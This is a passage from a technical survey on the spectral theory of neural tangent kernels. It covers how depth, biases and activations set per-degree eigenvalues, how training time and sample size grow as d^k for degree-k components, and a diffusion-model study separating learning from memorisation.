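With a trainable bias, each degree's weight also depends on the Hermite coefficient of the next degree. For the ReLU, with the usual factor of 2, the bias adds the term κ_0(t) = 1/2 + t/π + t³/(6π) + …, which supplies the missing odd powers. In 100 dimensions, μ_3 rises from zero to about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, between μ_2 (9.44 × 10⁻⁵) and μ_4 (1.50 × 10⁻⁸).

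A random initial bias changes the kernel further, because it gives all inputs a common component. If the weights contribute a fraction p of the pre-activation's variance and the bias contributes the remaining 1 − p, the correlation is pt + 1 − p instead of t. Each power of this expression contains every lower power of t. Murray and colleagues assume random initial biases, but their formula uses the simpler bias term above and omits this shift in the correlation. The formula is exact when the first layer has no bias or one that starts at zero.

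Moving the ReLU's corner from zero to s also breaks the symmetry. The second derivative of max(z − s, 0) is a spike at s, so integrating by parts twice gives, for k ≥ 2,

a_k = φ(s) h_(k−2)(s)/√(k(k − 1)),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. At s = 0 the odd coefficients vanish, as they should. Moving the corner to s = 1 restores degree three but removes a_4, because h_2(1) = 0. Degree four keeps a positive eigenvalue, since t⁶ contributes to it, but that eigenvalue is of order d^(−5) instead of d^(−4).

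### What extra layers do

A second hidden layer restores the odd degrees, even without biases. ReLU outputs are non-negative, so after one layer the cosine between perpendicular inputs rises from 0 to 1/π. The next layer applies κ_1 to cosines centred on 1/π, where every derivative of κ_1 is positive, so every power of t appears.

For general activations, Murray and colleagues compute each layer's coefficients from those of the layer before. They substitute one power series into another to track the cosine, then multiply series to obtain the NTK. Applying this to the ReLU recursion gives the following shares of the trace in the limit of large d:

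| Layers of weights | Degree 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 23.9% | 0 | 10.2% |
| 3 | 22.9% | 31.9% | 20.5% | 6.1% | 18.6% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 22.8% | 16.6% | 7.5% | 26.5% |
| 5 | 28.6% | 17.4% | 13.6% | 7.5% | 32.9% |
| 6 | 29.9% | 13.9% | 11.4% | 7.0% | 37.8% |

Adding layers shifts weight from the linear and quadratic functions to the constant function and to high-degree functions. The quadratic share is largest with two layers of weights, and the cubic share is largest with four.

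Yang and Salman found the same trend in a much larger survey. They computed eigenvalues up to degree eight on the Boolean cube in 128 dimensions, for ReLU and erf networks with 1 to 128 hidden layers. They varied the bias variance from 0 to 4 and, for erf, the weight variance from 1 to 5. For each degree, they found the depth that maximized its share of the trace. This depth increased with degree for ReLU networks, and for erf networks it increased within the odd degrees and within the even degrees. The effect was much stronger for erf. Zero bias variance generally gave the largest shares for ReLU networks and for the odd degrees of erf networks. Depth mattered less at higher degrees, because the shares at nearby depths were almost the same.

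They then trained ReLU networks with 1,000 neurons per layer and 0 to 10 hidden layers. Each target was a random combination of ten products of k coordinates, for k from 0 to 3. Training ran for 100,000 steps on fresh batches of 1,000 examples, with 100 random starts per setting. The depth with the lowest validation loss increased with the degree, and the loss rose steadily as networks became deeper or shallower than that. The pattern also appeared for Gaussian inputs and for inputs on the sphere, though the losses at degree three agreed less closely across the three distributions.

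These runs trained only the last layer, so they test the random-feature kernel, not the NTK. They are also better evidence about training time than about sample size, because each network saw 10⁸ examples, while the cube in 128 dimensions has only 341,376 products of three coordinates.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the best number of hidden layers was one when only the last layer was trained and about five when all layers were trained. These results show that an optimal depth exists, but they don't link it to a particular degree because real labels mix many degrees.

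### Training all layers or only the last

For a two-layer ReLU network, training the hidden weights changes the random-feature kernel into the NTK and multiplies degree k's share of the power series by (k + 1)/2. This halves the constant's share, leaves the linear share at 50%, and raises the quadratic share from 15.9% to 23.9%. Yang and Salman likewise found across their survey that the NTK usually gave larger shares to high degrees and smaller ones to degree zero.

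An experiment compared training only the last layer with training all layers on polynomial targets of degree zero to six. It used ReLU and erf networks with one to five hidden layers, several weight and bias variances, three learning rates and one random start per setting. Training just the last layer did meaningfully better only on constant targets.

Shares of the trace did not predict every result. For some erf networks, the random-feature kernel had the larger share at a degree above zero, yet training only the last layer of an erf network was never better than training all layers. Yang and Salman did not resolve this discrepancy. Part of the explanation may be that the NTK is the random-feature kernel plus contributions from the earlier layers, none of which has a negative eigenvalue. Each NTK eigenvalue is therefore at least as large as its random-feature counterpart, even where its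 share of the trace is smaller. At the same learning rate, a larger eigenvalue means faster training.

### Which layer contributes which degree

The NTK is a sum of one kernel per layer, so we can also ask how much each layer's weights contribute at each degree. *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis* (Dandi and Jacot, 2021) showed that in two-layer networks, the contribution of the hidden weights relative to the output weights grows with degree. Its theorem gives the hidden-to-output ratio of the coefficients at degree k as k², but this combines formulas for two different normalisations of the Hermite polynomials. With orthonormal polynomials throughout, the coefficients are k a_k² for the hidden weights and a_k² for the output weights, so the ratio is k.

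The same pattern holds in a ReLU network with three layers of weights. Each layer contributes exactly one to the trace of three, but divides it differently among the degrees:

| Trained weights | Degree 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0 | 0.302 | 0.276 | 0.088 |
| Second layer | 0.192 | 0.355 | 0.202 | 0.067 |
| Last layer | 0.494 | 0.302 | 0.138 | 0.029 |

The first layer supplies almost half of the weight on the cubic term and none of the weight on the constant term. Its kernel contains a factor κ_0 for each ReLU between its weights and the output, and each factor increases the weight on higher powers of t. Dandi and Jacot measured the layers' contributions in finite networks, on spherical harmonics in 2 and 10 dimensions and on MNIST, and report that the measurements support the analysis.

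### Very deep networks

The effect of depth depends on how each layer maps the cosine between two inputs to the cosine at the next layer. *Emergence of Globally Attracting Fixed Points in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) writes this map in Hermite coefficients to analyse where the cosines converge. Where they converge depends on whether a layer shrinks or stretches small differences between inputs. Each layer multiplies the squared size of these differences by χ = σ_w² E[σ′(z)²], where σ_w² is the weight variance and z has the variance that pre-activations reach in deep layers. Networks are called ordered if χ < 1, chaotic if χ > 1, and at the "edge of chaos" if χ = 1. A bias-free ReLU network with the usual σ_w² = 2 is at the edge.

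In the ordered phase the kernel approaches a constant, and the network can learn little beyond a constant function. In the chaotic phase the kernel's value at identical inputs grows exponentially with depth. Its values at distinct inputs level off, so for almost all pairs of inputs they become negligible relative to the kernel's trace.

Erf networks with large weights can lose the preference for low degrees. Yang and Salman computed the random-feature kernel of a bias-free erf network with 32 layers and weight variance 4, on the Boolean cube in seven dimensions. All its nonzero eigenvalues were equal, so the untrained network's output is white noise on the odd functions. By contrast, for a ReLU network with two hidden layers and weight and bias variances of 2, the constant function accounted for more than 80% of the kernel's trace.

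They also saw the difference in actual networks. They sampled 10,000 random networks with two hidden layers of 40 neurons and rounded each output to +1 or −1. With ReLU, a single function accounted for more than 10% of the samples, while with erf and weight variance 4, no function appeared twice.

In *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) proved how fast the NTK loses information about the inputs as depth grows. In the ordered and chaotic phases, its values at distinct inputs approach a constant exponentially fast in the number of layers L. At the edge of chaos, the kernel divided by L converges much more slowly, at rate log(L)/L, to a limit that has one value for identical inputs and a smaller value for all pairs of distinct inputs.

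For the ReLU, the recursion gives this limit explicitly. After ℓ layers, the cosine between two distinct inputs is about 1 − 9π²/(2ℓ²), so κ_0 is about 1 − 3/ℓ. The NTK then satisfies Θ_ℓ ≈ (1 − 3/ℓ)Θ_(ℓ−1) + 1, so it grows as ℓ/4, compared with ℓ for identical inputs. The constant function's share of the trace therefore tends to a quarter, while the other three quarters moves to ever higher degrees, leaving every other fixed degree with a share that tends to zero.

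The kernel is a poor guide to what very deep networks can learn, because ordinary training can succeed where the kernel fails. Hayou and colleagues trained networks on MNIST both by ordinary gradient descent and by fitting the linearised model. Both methods worked with 3 layers, but with 30 layers they worked only when the network was initialised at the edge of chaos. With 300 layers, ordinary training still succeeded at the edge of chaos, while the linearised model stayed at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, for every initialisation.

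### How far design can raise an eigenvalue

Any kernel produced by adding depth can also be produced by a two-layer network with a different activation. For any non-negative coefficients b_k with a finite sum, a two-layer network whose activation has coefficients a_k = √(b_k/(k + 1)) has an NTK with exactly the coefficients b_k. Murray and colleagues credit Simon and colleagues with showing in 2022 that shallow, bias-free networks can realise any dot-product kernel in this way.

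The trace bound μ_k ≤ κ(1)/N(d,k) holds for every choice of activation, biases and depth, even if the architecture changes with d. In 100 dimensions, the two-layer ReLU NTK already gives 23.9% of its trace to quadratic functions, so no other network with the same trace can have a quadratic eigenvalue more than 4.2 times larger. With the trace fixed, a poor choice of activation can make μ_k much smaller than order d^(−k), or zero, but no choice can make it larger than that order.

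## Training time: the order in which gradient descent fits the degrees

Since μ_k is at most of order d^(−k) for any architecture, gradient descent needs a time of order at least d^k to fit a degree-k component, even with unlimited data. To see this, let n grow in the equation for how a wide network's output changes with training time s. The average over examples becomes an average over the input distribution, and any random noise in the answers averages out:

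df(x)/ds = −E_{x′}[K(x, x′)(f(x′) − f*(x′))],

where f* is the target function. The right-hand side is minus the kernel's operator applied to the error f − f*, and the operator multiplies every degree-k harmonic by μ_k. If the network starts at zero output, the degree-k part of the error is therefore exp(−μ_k s) times its starting value. Writing f*_k for the degree-k component of the target, the mean squared error at time s is

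Σ_k exp(−2μ_k s) E[f*_k(x)²].

Each degree shrinks at its own rate, whatever the rest of the target looks like. Cutting a component to a hundredth of its size takes a time of ln(100)/μ_k, or about 4.6/μ_k. For the two-layer ReLU NTK without biases in 100 dimensions, this gives:

| Degree k | μ_k | Time for a hundredfold cut | Share of the component left at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.323 | 14 | 0% |
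| 1 | 0.0100 | 460 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 9.44 × 10⁻⁵ | 49,000 | 91% |
| 4 | 1.50 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 99.998% |

At s = 1,000 the network has fitted the linear part of the target almost perfectly but has barely started on the quadratic part. On a logarithmic time axis, the error falls in steps separated by long plateaus.

Increasing the step size does not remove the gap in training time between degrees. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies the degree-k error by 1 − ημ_k at each step, so the degree-zero (constant) error grows without limit if η exceeds 2/μ_0, which is about 6.2. With η = 6, reducing the error by a factor of 100 still takes about 8,100 steps for degree two and about 51 million for degree four.

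### A convergence theorem for finite networks

The infinite-width theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers any fixed training time, but a time of order d^k grows with the dimension. We therefore need to know how wide a finite network must be to follow these dynamics for that long.

Cao and colleagues proved a result of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks without biases. Take the eigenfunctions belonging to the largest few distinct eigenvalues of the kernel. Let r be their number and λ_r the smallest of their eigenvalues, and let V be the n × r matrix of their values at the training inputs, divided by √n. Then Vᵀ(y − ŷ_s) measures how much of these eigenfunctions remains in the training error after s steps. With high probability,

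‖Vᵀ(y − ŷ_s)‖/√n ≤ 2(1 − λ_r)^s ‖Vᵀy‖/√n + ε.

The theorem has two main conditions, which hold up to logarithmic factors:

- The number of examples n is at least ε⁻² times the larger of 1/(λ_r − λ_(r+1))² and M⁴r², where M is a bound on the size of the eigenfunctions.
- The width is at least a polynomial in s, 1/λ_r and 1/ε.

The labels can be any numbers between −1 and 1, and the network doesn't have to be wide enough to fit them all. It can learn the components with large eigenvalues even if it never fits the rest. The theorem bounds only the training error along the chosen eigenfunctions, so it does not by itself bound the test error.

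The theorem's conditions are far from practical. In 100 dimensions, covering degrees zero to two means controlling 5,150 functions. This requires about 7 × 10¹⁴ examples, not counting the factor ε⁻², because a normalised harmonic of degree two can be as large as √N(d,2). The proof uses a width of order λ_r^(−14), which is more than 10⁵⁰ neurons in the same case. Cao and colleagues' corollary for high dimension gives a convergence rate that is too fast by a factor of d because it uses their incorrect eigenvalue bound, but the theorem does not use that bound.

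Their experiments used much smaller networks, with 4,096 hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 examples on the sphere in 10 dimensions. The target was a sum of harmonics of degrees one, two and four. The degree-one part of the training error vanished first, then the degree-two part, and the degree-four part last. The order stayed the same when they gave the higher degrees larger coefficients. The errors fell along nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which is consistent with exponential decay.

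They also tried targets with components of many degrees, such as sums of cosines. Early in training, some components of the error rose before they fell, which they attribute to the influence of components they were not tracking. This could not happen with unlimited uniform data, but on a finite sample the harmonics are only approximately orthogonal. Gradient descent also fit low degrees first in three tests with nonuniform inputs, including one with three quarters of the data on one half of the sphere.

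### High frequencies and uneven data

In a fixed dimension, eigenvalues that fall as k^(−d) give training times that grow as k^d. On the circle, training time should therefore grow as k², and Basri and colleagues report that this prediction was quite accurate for both shallow and realistic deep networks. In one example, a network learning a sum of two sine waves with frequencies 4 and 14 fitted the slower wave after 50 epochs (passes through the data) but needed about 22,000 to fit the whole function. The k² law predicts a ratio of only about 12, so this example supports the predicted order of learning better than the predicted rate.

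Real data are rarely uniform, and Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, worked out how training time depends on the density of the inputs. They considered a two-layer ReLU network with biases, training only the hidden layer, on a circle divided into regions of constant density p. In their analysis, an eigenfunction φ with eigenvalue λ satisfies

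φ″ = −(p/(πλ)) φ.

Within each region, φ is therefore a sine wave whose frequency is proportional to √(p/λ). A target of frequency k matches an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue λ is proportional to p/k², so fitting the target in that region takes time proportional to k²/p. Their theorem bounds the time to fit the target on the whole circle by order k²/p*, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density on the circle.

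In an experiment with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, the median ratios of the training speeds were 1 : 1.96 : 3.89. On the sphere in three dimensions, halves with density ratios of 2, 3 and 4 gave speed ratios of only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. The researchers attribute this gap to sensitivity to sampling. The general law k^d/p* for higher dimensions is a conjecture based on such experiments.

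Stopping training early to avoid fitting noise is harder when the data are unevenly dense. A network may fit rapidly varying noise where data are dense before it learns a slowly varying signal where data are sparse. Earlier work proved that networks learn low frequencies first when the density is piecewise constant, and *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) extends the proof to other densities.

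### Why training error can fall while test error stays flat

With a finite dataset, the vector e of errors at the training inputs obeys de/ds = −(K_n/n)e, so the eigenvalues of K_n/n set the rates at which the errors decay. For degrees k with far fewer harmonics than there are training examples, the corresponding eigenvalues are close to μ_k, and training fits these degrees almost as it would with unlimited data.

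The higher degrees together add roughly w times the identity matrix to K_n, where w is the sum of their degree weights. This is because P_k(t) is one for identical inputs but nearly zero for most other pairs. Every remaining direction of the training error then shrinks at a rate of about w/n, whatever its degree.

With 1,000 training examples in 100 dimensions, there are more examples than linear harmonics (100) but fewer than quadratic ones (5,049). For the two-layer ReLU NTK, degrees two and above have a total weight of w = 0.677. The remaining training error shrinks at a rate of about 0.00068, seven times μ_2, and falls a hundredfold in about 6,800 time units. The actual rates vary around this average because 1,000 is not negligible compared with 5,049. The error falls this fast because the network corrects each example separately. These corrections hardly change the predictions on new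 data, since the high-degree part of K(x, x_j) is large at x = x_j and small at almost every other input.

Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods*, proved that training follows this pattern for dot-product kernels under conditions that certain fully connected networks satisfy. The inputs are uniform on the scaled sphere. Suppose that n lies between d^q and d^(q+1) for a whole number q, and that s lies between d^j and d^(j+1), with both some power of d away from the ends of their ranges. With unlimited data, the model at time s is then close to the component of the target of degree j or less. With n examples, it is close to the component of degree min(j, q) or less. The training error matches the unlimited-data error while s is much smaller than n, and tends to zero once s is much larger than n. This produces three stages:

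| Training time s | Training error | Test error | Error with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below n | Falls degree by degree | Same as training error | Same as training error |
| Well above n, below d^(q+1) | Near zero | Flat | Same as test error |
| Above d^(q+1) | Near zero | Flat | Continues to fall |

In the middle row, the model fits its training data almost perfectly, yet it predicts new inputs as well as a model trained for the same time on unlimited data. Ghosh and colleagues connect this to the "deep bootstrap", which other researchers had observed in practical networks. In this effect, test error stays close to what training on fresh data would give, even after training error has fallen far below it.

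The middle or last stage can be missing. Without label noise, the middle stage disappears if the target has no component above degree q, because nothing is left to memorise. It also disappears if n is proportional to an integer power of d. The last stage disappears if the kernel's eigenvalue is zero for every component of the target above degree q.

Ghosh and colleagues simulated the dynamics with 8,000 noise-free examples in 400 dimensions. One target was 1/2 + x_1/√2 + (x_1² − 1)/√8, whose quadratic part has about a quarter of its mean square. The 80,199 quadratic harmonics in 400 dimensions far outnumber the examples, so the theorem predicts that test error will level off at about a quarter of its starting value. The simulations, which used the random-feature kernel of a ReLU network, clearly showed all three stages, though the steps were less sharp than in the limit. For a cubic target,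 they added a cubic Hermite polynomial to the ReLU, since the ReLU alone gives the kernel no degree-three component. Networks with 400,000 random hidden neurons, trained by stochastic gradient descent on the output weights, behaved qualitatively the same way.

The stages are easiest to see when the inputs are high-dimensional, training is very long and the loss is squared error. Ghosh and colleagues note that in classification, a model may continue to improve after it classifies every training example correctly.

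A "flat" test error can also change by an amount that vanishes as d grows. This matters for smooth targets, because their best achievable error also tends to zero. Lu and colleagues prove that the error for these targets can grow by a factor that is a power of d during an interval of training before the model fits its data exactly. For rougher targets, the error stays at the best possible order up to that point.

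### Learning and memorisation in diffusion models

A similar separation of time scales appears in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by learning to remove noise. The network learns the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's probability density. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) studied how the NTK affects this training in *First Learn, Then Memorize*. The main difference from ordinary regression is that the network sees each training sample several times with different noise. Two noisy copies of one sample are further from perpendicular than two independent inputs are, so the kernel links them more strongly.

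Suppose there are n samples with c noisy copies each, where c is fixed and n lies well between d^k and d^(k+1). Urfin and colleagues' theorem for polynomial scaling describes the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix for all nc inputs:

- For each degree p from 1 to k, about d^p/p! eigenvalues are of order nc/d^p.
- If c is greater than one, a further group of order d^k/k! eigenvalues is of order c, however large n is.

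The eigenvalues for degree p give a learning time of order d^p in the units used here, just as in ordinary regression. The additional group of eigenvalues is associated with memorising the noise on individual samples, which happens only at times of order n. The network therefore memorises noise after it has learned every degree it can, and more data delays memorisation further. At any fixed k, memorisation is only partial, and the learned score can reproduce the training samples only if n grows faster than every power of d.

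The analysis assumes an infinitely wide network in the lazy regime, a smooth kernel of the form f(⟨x, x′⟩/d), and a noise level and noisy copies that stay fixed throughout training. The data can have different variances in different directions, but they must be a linear transformation of independent coordinates. The result for polynomial scaling requires further assumptions. The ReLU NTK is not smooth at t = 1, but Urfin and colleagues used it for their numerical check in 64 dimensions with n = 2d².

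Urfin and colleagues also computed the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network on small greyscale photographs of faces. Its eigenvalues formed two groups, one that grew with n and one that did not. The first group contained about n eigenvalues, whereas the theory predicts d when n is proportional to d. They suggest that this happens because natural images have uneven variances and low intrinsic dimension, which can also merge the groups for different degrees. The measurements therefore support the split between learning and memorisation, but not a separate step for each degree.

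When they kept only the r largest eigenvalues, the model began to produce plausible faces at an r that hardly depended on n, and began to copy training images at an r that grew in proportion to n. The two groups of eigenvalues also persisted in a finite U-Net, a common image network, whose kernel changed during training. As this network trained on 256 images, the share of its generated images that copied a training image rose from zero to 86%. A penalty that suppressed the smaller eigenvalues kept this share at zero for 10,000 steps, whereas it reached about half without the penalty.

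### Slow to fit and impossible to identify

"Spectral bias" can mean that high-degree components are slow to fit, or that a small dataset does not contain enough information to identify them. The training time and the number of samples needed for degree k are both of order d^k, so the two problems are easy to confuse, but longer training fixes only slow fitting.

In 100 dimensions, a network with 100,000 examples has fitted less than a tenth of a quadratic component after 1,000 time units, and longer training fits the rest. With 1,000 examples, the network cannot recover a general quadratic function however long it trains, because 1,000 labels cannot determine 5,049 coefficients.

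Kernel regression with λ = 0 computes the result of unlimited training in closed form, so no component is slow to fit, but it still cannot recover that quadratic function from 1,000 examples.

Changing the loss has a similar limitation. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* proposes loss functions that speed up convergence. But if the kernel is fixed, its matrix is invertible, and the loss is a positive definite quadratic function of the training errors, training from zero output still ends at the same smallest-norm function that fits the data exactly.

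A kernel can train more slowly than another and still generalise better. Ghosh and colleagues studied targets that do not change when the input coordinates shift cyclically, and averaged the kernel over all d shifts. With n examples, the averaged kernel learned as much as the original would from nd examples, but took about d times longer to fit its training data.

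## Sample size: why about d^k examples are needed for degree k

With unlimited training time, the number of examples n determines which degrees a dot-product kernel can learn. Ghorbani and colleagues proved the central result in work that they posted in 2019 and published in 2021. The n inputs are independent and uniform on the scaled sphere, and each answer is the target f* plus noise of variance τ². Call E[f*_k(x)²], the mean square of the target's degree-k component, its energy at degree k. Suppose that

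d^(ℓ+δ) ≤ n ≤ d^(ℓ+1−δ)

for a whole number ℓ and a fixed δ > 0. Then, with high probability, the test error of kernel ridge regression is

Σ_{k>ℓ} E[f*_k(x)²] + o(1) · (E[f*(x)²] + τ²),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero as d grows. The fit recovers the components of degree ℓ or less almost perfectly and learns essentially nothing of the others. No other method based on a dot-product kernel has a smaller error in this limit.

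The result has two halves with different conditions. The lower bound on the error holds for every dot-product kernel with a finite mean square. The matching upper bound also needs the low-degree eigenvalues to be large enough. Let

w = Σ_{k>ℓ} μ_k N(d,k)

be the total degree weight above ℓ. Every μ_k with k ≤ ℓ must then be at least a constant times w/d^ℓ. By the limit law for low degrees, this holds if κ and its first ℓ derivatives are positive at zero. The ridge λ can be any positive number below d^ℓ times the smallest of μ_0, …, μ_ℓ, a limit that does not shrink as d grows.

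The two-layer ReLU NTK without biases meets the condition only up to ℓ = 2, because μ_3 is zero. A trainable bias or a third layer of weights removes this obstacle.

Both halves hold for each fixed target, not just for the worst target in some class, and the target's norm ‖f*‖_K need not be finite. For example, nearly all the energy of x_1³ − 3x_1 is at degree three. A fully connected network of any depth in the lazy regime therefore needs n to be at least d^(3−δ) to do noticeably better on this target than always predicting zero, even though the target depends on a single coordinate.

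### Why fewer examples cannot be enough

When a method minimises any loss on the training examples plus a penalty on ‖f‖_K, its solution has the form

f̂(x) = Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i).

Gradient descent from zero output also keeps the predictor in this form, since each update adds multiples of the functions K(x, x_i). All these methods therefore choose a function from the same space S, spanned by the n kernel functions. The degree-(ℓ+1) harmonics form a space of dimension N(d,ℓ+1), which is larger than n, so S cannot contain all of them.

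This count shows that S misses some functions of degree ℓ + 1, but not that it misses a particular target. Rotation symmetry fills the gap. Let P_S be the projection onto S, so that P_S f* is the best possible fit, with coefficients a_i chosen in full knowledge of the target. Rotating all the training inputs rotates S with them, and the rotated inputs are just as likely as the original ones. The average of P_S over training sets is therefore an operator that rotations leave unchanged. Like the kernel's own operator, it multiplies all degree-k harmonics by one number c_k, which lies between zero and one. The trace of P_S is the dimension of S, which is at most n, so

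Σ_k c_k N(d,k) ≤ n, and hence c_k ≤ n/N(d,k).

The average error of the best fit is

Σ_k (1 − c_k) E[f*_k(x)²].

The n examples thus provide n directions, and capturing all of degree k takes N(d,k) of them. If n is far below N(d,ℓ+1), these directions capture almost none of the energy at any degree above ℓ. The argument assumes only that the kernel is a function of the angle between inputs, so the bound still holds with a better activation or more layers.

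Ghorbani and colleagues proved that the bound holds for almost every training set, not just on average. They write the energy that the best fit captures as vᵀU⁻¹v, where v_i is the average of f*(x)K(x, x_i) over new inputs x, and U_ij is the average of K(x, x_i)K(x, x_j). For a target with unit energy and no component of degree ℓ or less, the average of ‖v‖² is at most n times the largest μ_k² with k > ℓ. The smallest eigenvalue of U is at least about Σ_{k>ℓ} μ_k² N(d,k). Dividing the first bound by the second cancels the size of the kernel's eigenvalues and leaves at most about n/N(d,ℓ+1).

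### Splitting the kernel matrix

The upper bound comes from the structure of the kernel matrix K_n. Let Y_k be the matrix with n rows and N(d,k) columns that holds the values of the degree-k harmonics at the training inputs. The eigenfunction expansion gives

K_n = Σ_{k≤ℓ} μ_k Y_k Y_kᵀ + Σ_{k>ℓ} μ_k Y_k Y_kᵀ.

The first sum has far more examples than functions, so averages over the examples are close to averages over the sphere. The columns of Y_k are therefore nearly orthogonal, each with squared length close to n. By the addition theorem, the squares of the B harmonics of degree at most ℓ add up to exactly B at every input, so no single input can dominate the averages. A sample size well above B log B is enough for this approximation to hold. The first sum then has N(d,k) eigenvalues near nμ_k for each degree k ≤ ℓ. Under the theorem's conditions, these eigenvalues grow at least as fast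 as d^δ.

The second sum has far more functions than examples. By the addition theorem, Y_k Y_kᵀ is N(d,k) times the matrix with entries P_k(t_ij), where t_ij is the cosine of the angle between inputs i and j. The matrix of P_k(t_ij) values has ones on its diagonal, and its other entries have typical size N(d,k)^(−1/2). If the off-diagonal entries are negligible, the second sum is close to w times the identity matrix.

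Small entries do not guarantee a negligible matrix, however, because there are about n² of them. The sum of their squares is about n²/N(d,k), which tends to zero only if N(d,k) is much larger than n². Ghorbani and colleagues use this simple bound for degrees 2ℓ + 3 and above. For degrees ℓ + 1 to 2ℓ + 2 they have to show that positive and negative entries cancel. They bound the average trace of a high power of the off-diagonal matrix, which is a sum over closed loops of training inputs. The main tool is the identity

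E[P_k(t_12) P_k(t_23)] = P_k(t_13)/N(d,k),

where the average is over the input x_2 alone. If an input occurs only once in a loop, the identity removes it and contributes a factor of 1/N(d,k). There are at most n choices for that input, so each removal gains a factor of at least N(d,k)/n. The conclusion is

K_n ≈ Σ_{k≤ℓ} μ_k Y_k Y_kᵀ + wI.

### The high degrees as an added ridge

Kernel ridge regression uses the matrix K_n + λI, so the high degrees have nearly the same effect as increasing λ by w. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call this "self-induced regularization". It keeps the total ridge λ + w away from zero even when λ = 0.

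We can now follow the target's components through the fit. For k ≤ ℓ, the fit recovers a share

nμ_k/(nμ_k + λ + w)

of each degree-k coefficient, and this share tends to one because nμ_k grows without limit. The components above degree ℓ are uncorrelated with the low-degree harmonics, so they disturb the low-degree fit much as label noise would. Estimating B coefficients from n examples turns this disturbance into an error of at most about B/n times the noise variance plus the high-degree energy, which also tends to zero.

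On new inputs, the mean square of the prediction f̂'s high-degree part is at most about n/N(d,ℓ+1) times the mean square of the answers, because no μ_k above degree ℓ can exceed w/N(d,ℓ+1). This part is therefore negligible, and the target's energy above degree ℓ remains as error.

### Why near-interpolation is harmless

With λ close to zero, the fit passes almost exactly through every answer, including the noise. It can still predict well because it is the sum of a smooth low-degree polynomial and a narrow spike at each training input, which makes up the difference between the polynomial and the answer there. Each spike is a multiple of the kernel's high-degree part, which is close to zero away from that input.

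For the two-layer ReLU NTK in 100 dimensions, take ℓ = 2. The high-degree part of the kernel centered on a training input is 0.200 at that input and typically about 0.00003 in magnitude at another random input. Suppose there are 100,000 examples and the polynomial has a mean squared error of 0.2 on them. The spikes must correct this error at the training inputs, but their sum has a mean square of only about 0.0005 at a new input.

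Ghorbani and colleagues also bound the training error, which is at most about

(λ/(λ + w))² · (E[f*(x)²] + τ²).

With w = 0.2 and λ = 0.02, this is less than 1% of the mean square of the answers. For this kernel and ℓ = 2, the limiting test error is the same for much larger ridges, up to about 0.94. Their theorem requires λ to be positive, but the version that Misiakiewicz and Montanari state also allows λ = 0. Both versions exclude sample sizes comparable to N(d,k), where fitting noise can greatly increase the test error.

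### A worked example in 100 dimensions

Consider the two-layer ReLU NTK without biases in 100 dimensions, with no label noise and λ = 0. Let the target have energy 0.5 at degree one, 0.3 at degree two and 0.2 at degree four. With n = 1,000, which is d^1.5, the theorem applies with ℓ = 1 and predicts a test error of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With n = 100,000, which is d^2.5, it applies with ℓ = 2 and predicts 0.2.

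The theorem describes a limit, so it is worth checking how accurate these predictions are at d = 100. Misiakiewicz and Montanari present a more precise formula for ridge regression, which replaces the random matrix by a single effective ridge ρ. For λ = 0, ρ solves

Σ_k N(d,k) μ_k/(μ_k + ρ) = n.

The fit recovers a share s_k = μ_k/(μ_k + ρ) of each degree-k coefficient, and the test error without noise is

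Σ_k (1 − s_k)² E[f*_k(x)²] / (1 − (1/n) Σ_k N(d,k) s_k²).

The numerator is the energy that the fit misses. Dividing it by a number below one accounts for the error that this missing energy causes in the rest of the fit. Their theorem assumes more about the features than spherical harmonics satisfy, so the results here are approximations. The last column of the table gives the lowest average error that any dot-product kernel can achieve with a budget of n directions.

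| Examples n | Share of degree 2 learned | Share of degree 4 learned | Test error | Lower bound for any dot-product kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% | 0.002% | 0.518 | 0.447 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 0.7% | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 7% | 0.177 | 0.155 |
| 4,416,225 | 99.96% | 27% | 0.116 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.98% | 47% | 0.062 | 0 |
| 100,000,000 | 99.999% | 92% | 0.0015 | 0 |

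The theorem's predictions of 0.5 and 0.2 are within 4% of the more precise values. At n = 1,000, two effects on the error partly cancel. The fit already recovers 12% of each quadratic coefficient, which lowers the error, but the components it misses disturb the rest of the fit, which raises the error.

Degree four has 4,416,225 harmonics. Determining all their coefficients takes at least that many examples, and this kernel needs many more. At n = N(100,4), the product nμ_4 equals the weight of degree four, 0.066, while degrees six and above act as a ridge of 0.134. The fit therefore strongly shrinks every degree-four coefficient. It recovers half of each coefficient at about 11 million examples and 90% at about 84 million, or 19 times the number of harmonics.

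For degree two, by contrast, 90% recovery takes about 24,000 examples, less than five times the number of quadratic harmonics. The degrees above two have less than half the weight of degree two, so the ridge they add is relatively weak. In general, nμ_k exceeds the ridge from higher degrees once n passes about N(d,k) times w divided by the weight of degree k. The power d^k comes from the number of harmonics, while the constant in front depends on how the kernel's trace is divided among the degrees.

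This kernel has no cubic component, which also lengthens the plateau between the quadratic and quartic steps. The error is still 0.177 with d³ = 1,000,000 examples.

### Networks of finite width

The results so far assume an infinitely wide network. Ghorbani and colleagues also studied networks with unlimited data but only m neurons, whose hidden weights start at random values. For the random-feature model, they found the same staircase with m in place of n. If m lies between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ), the smallest possible error is the target's energy above degree ℓ.

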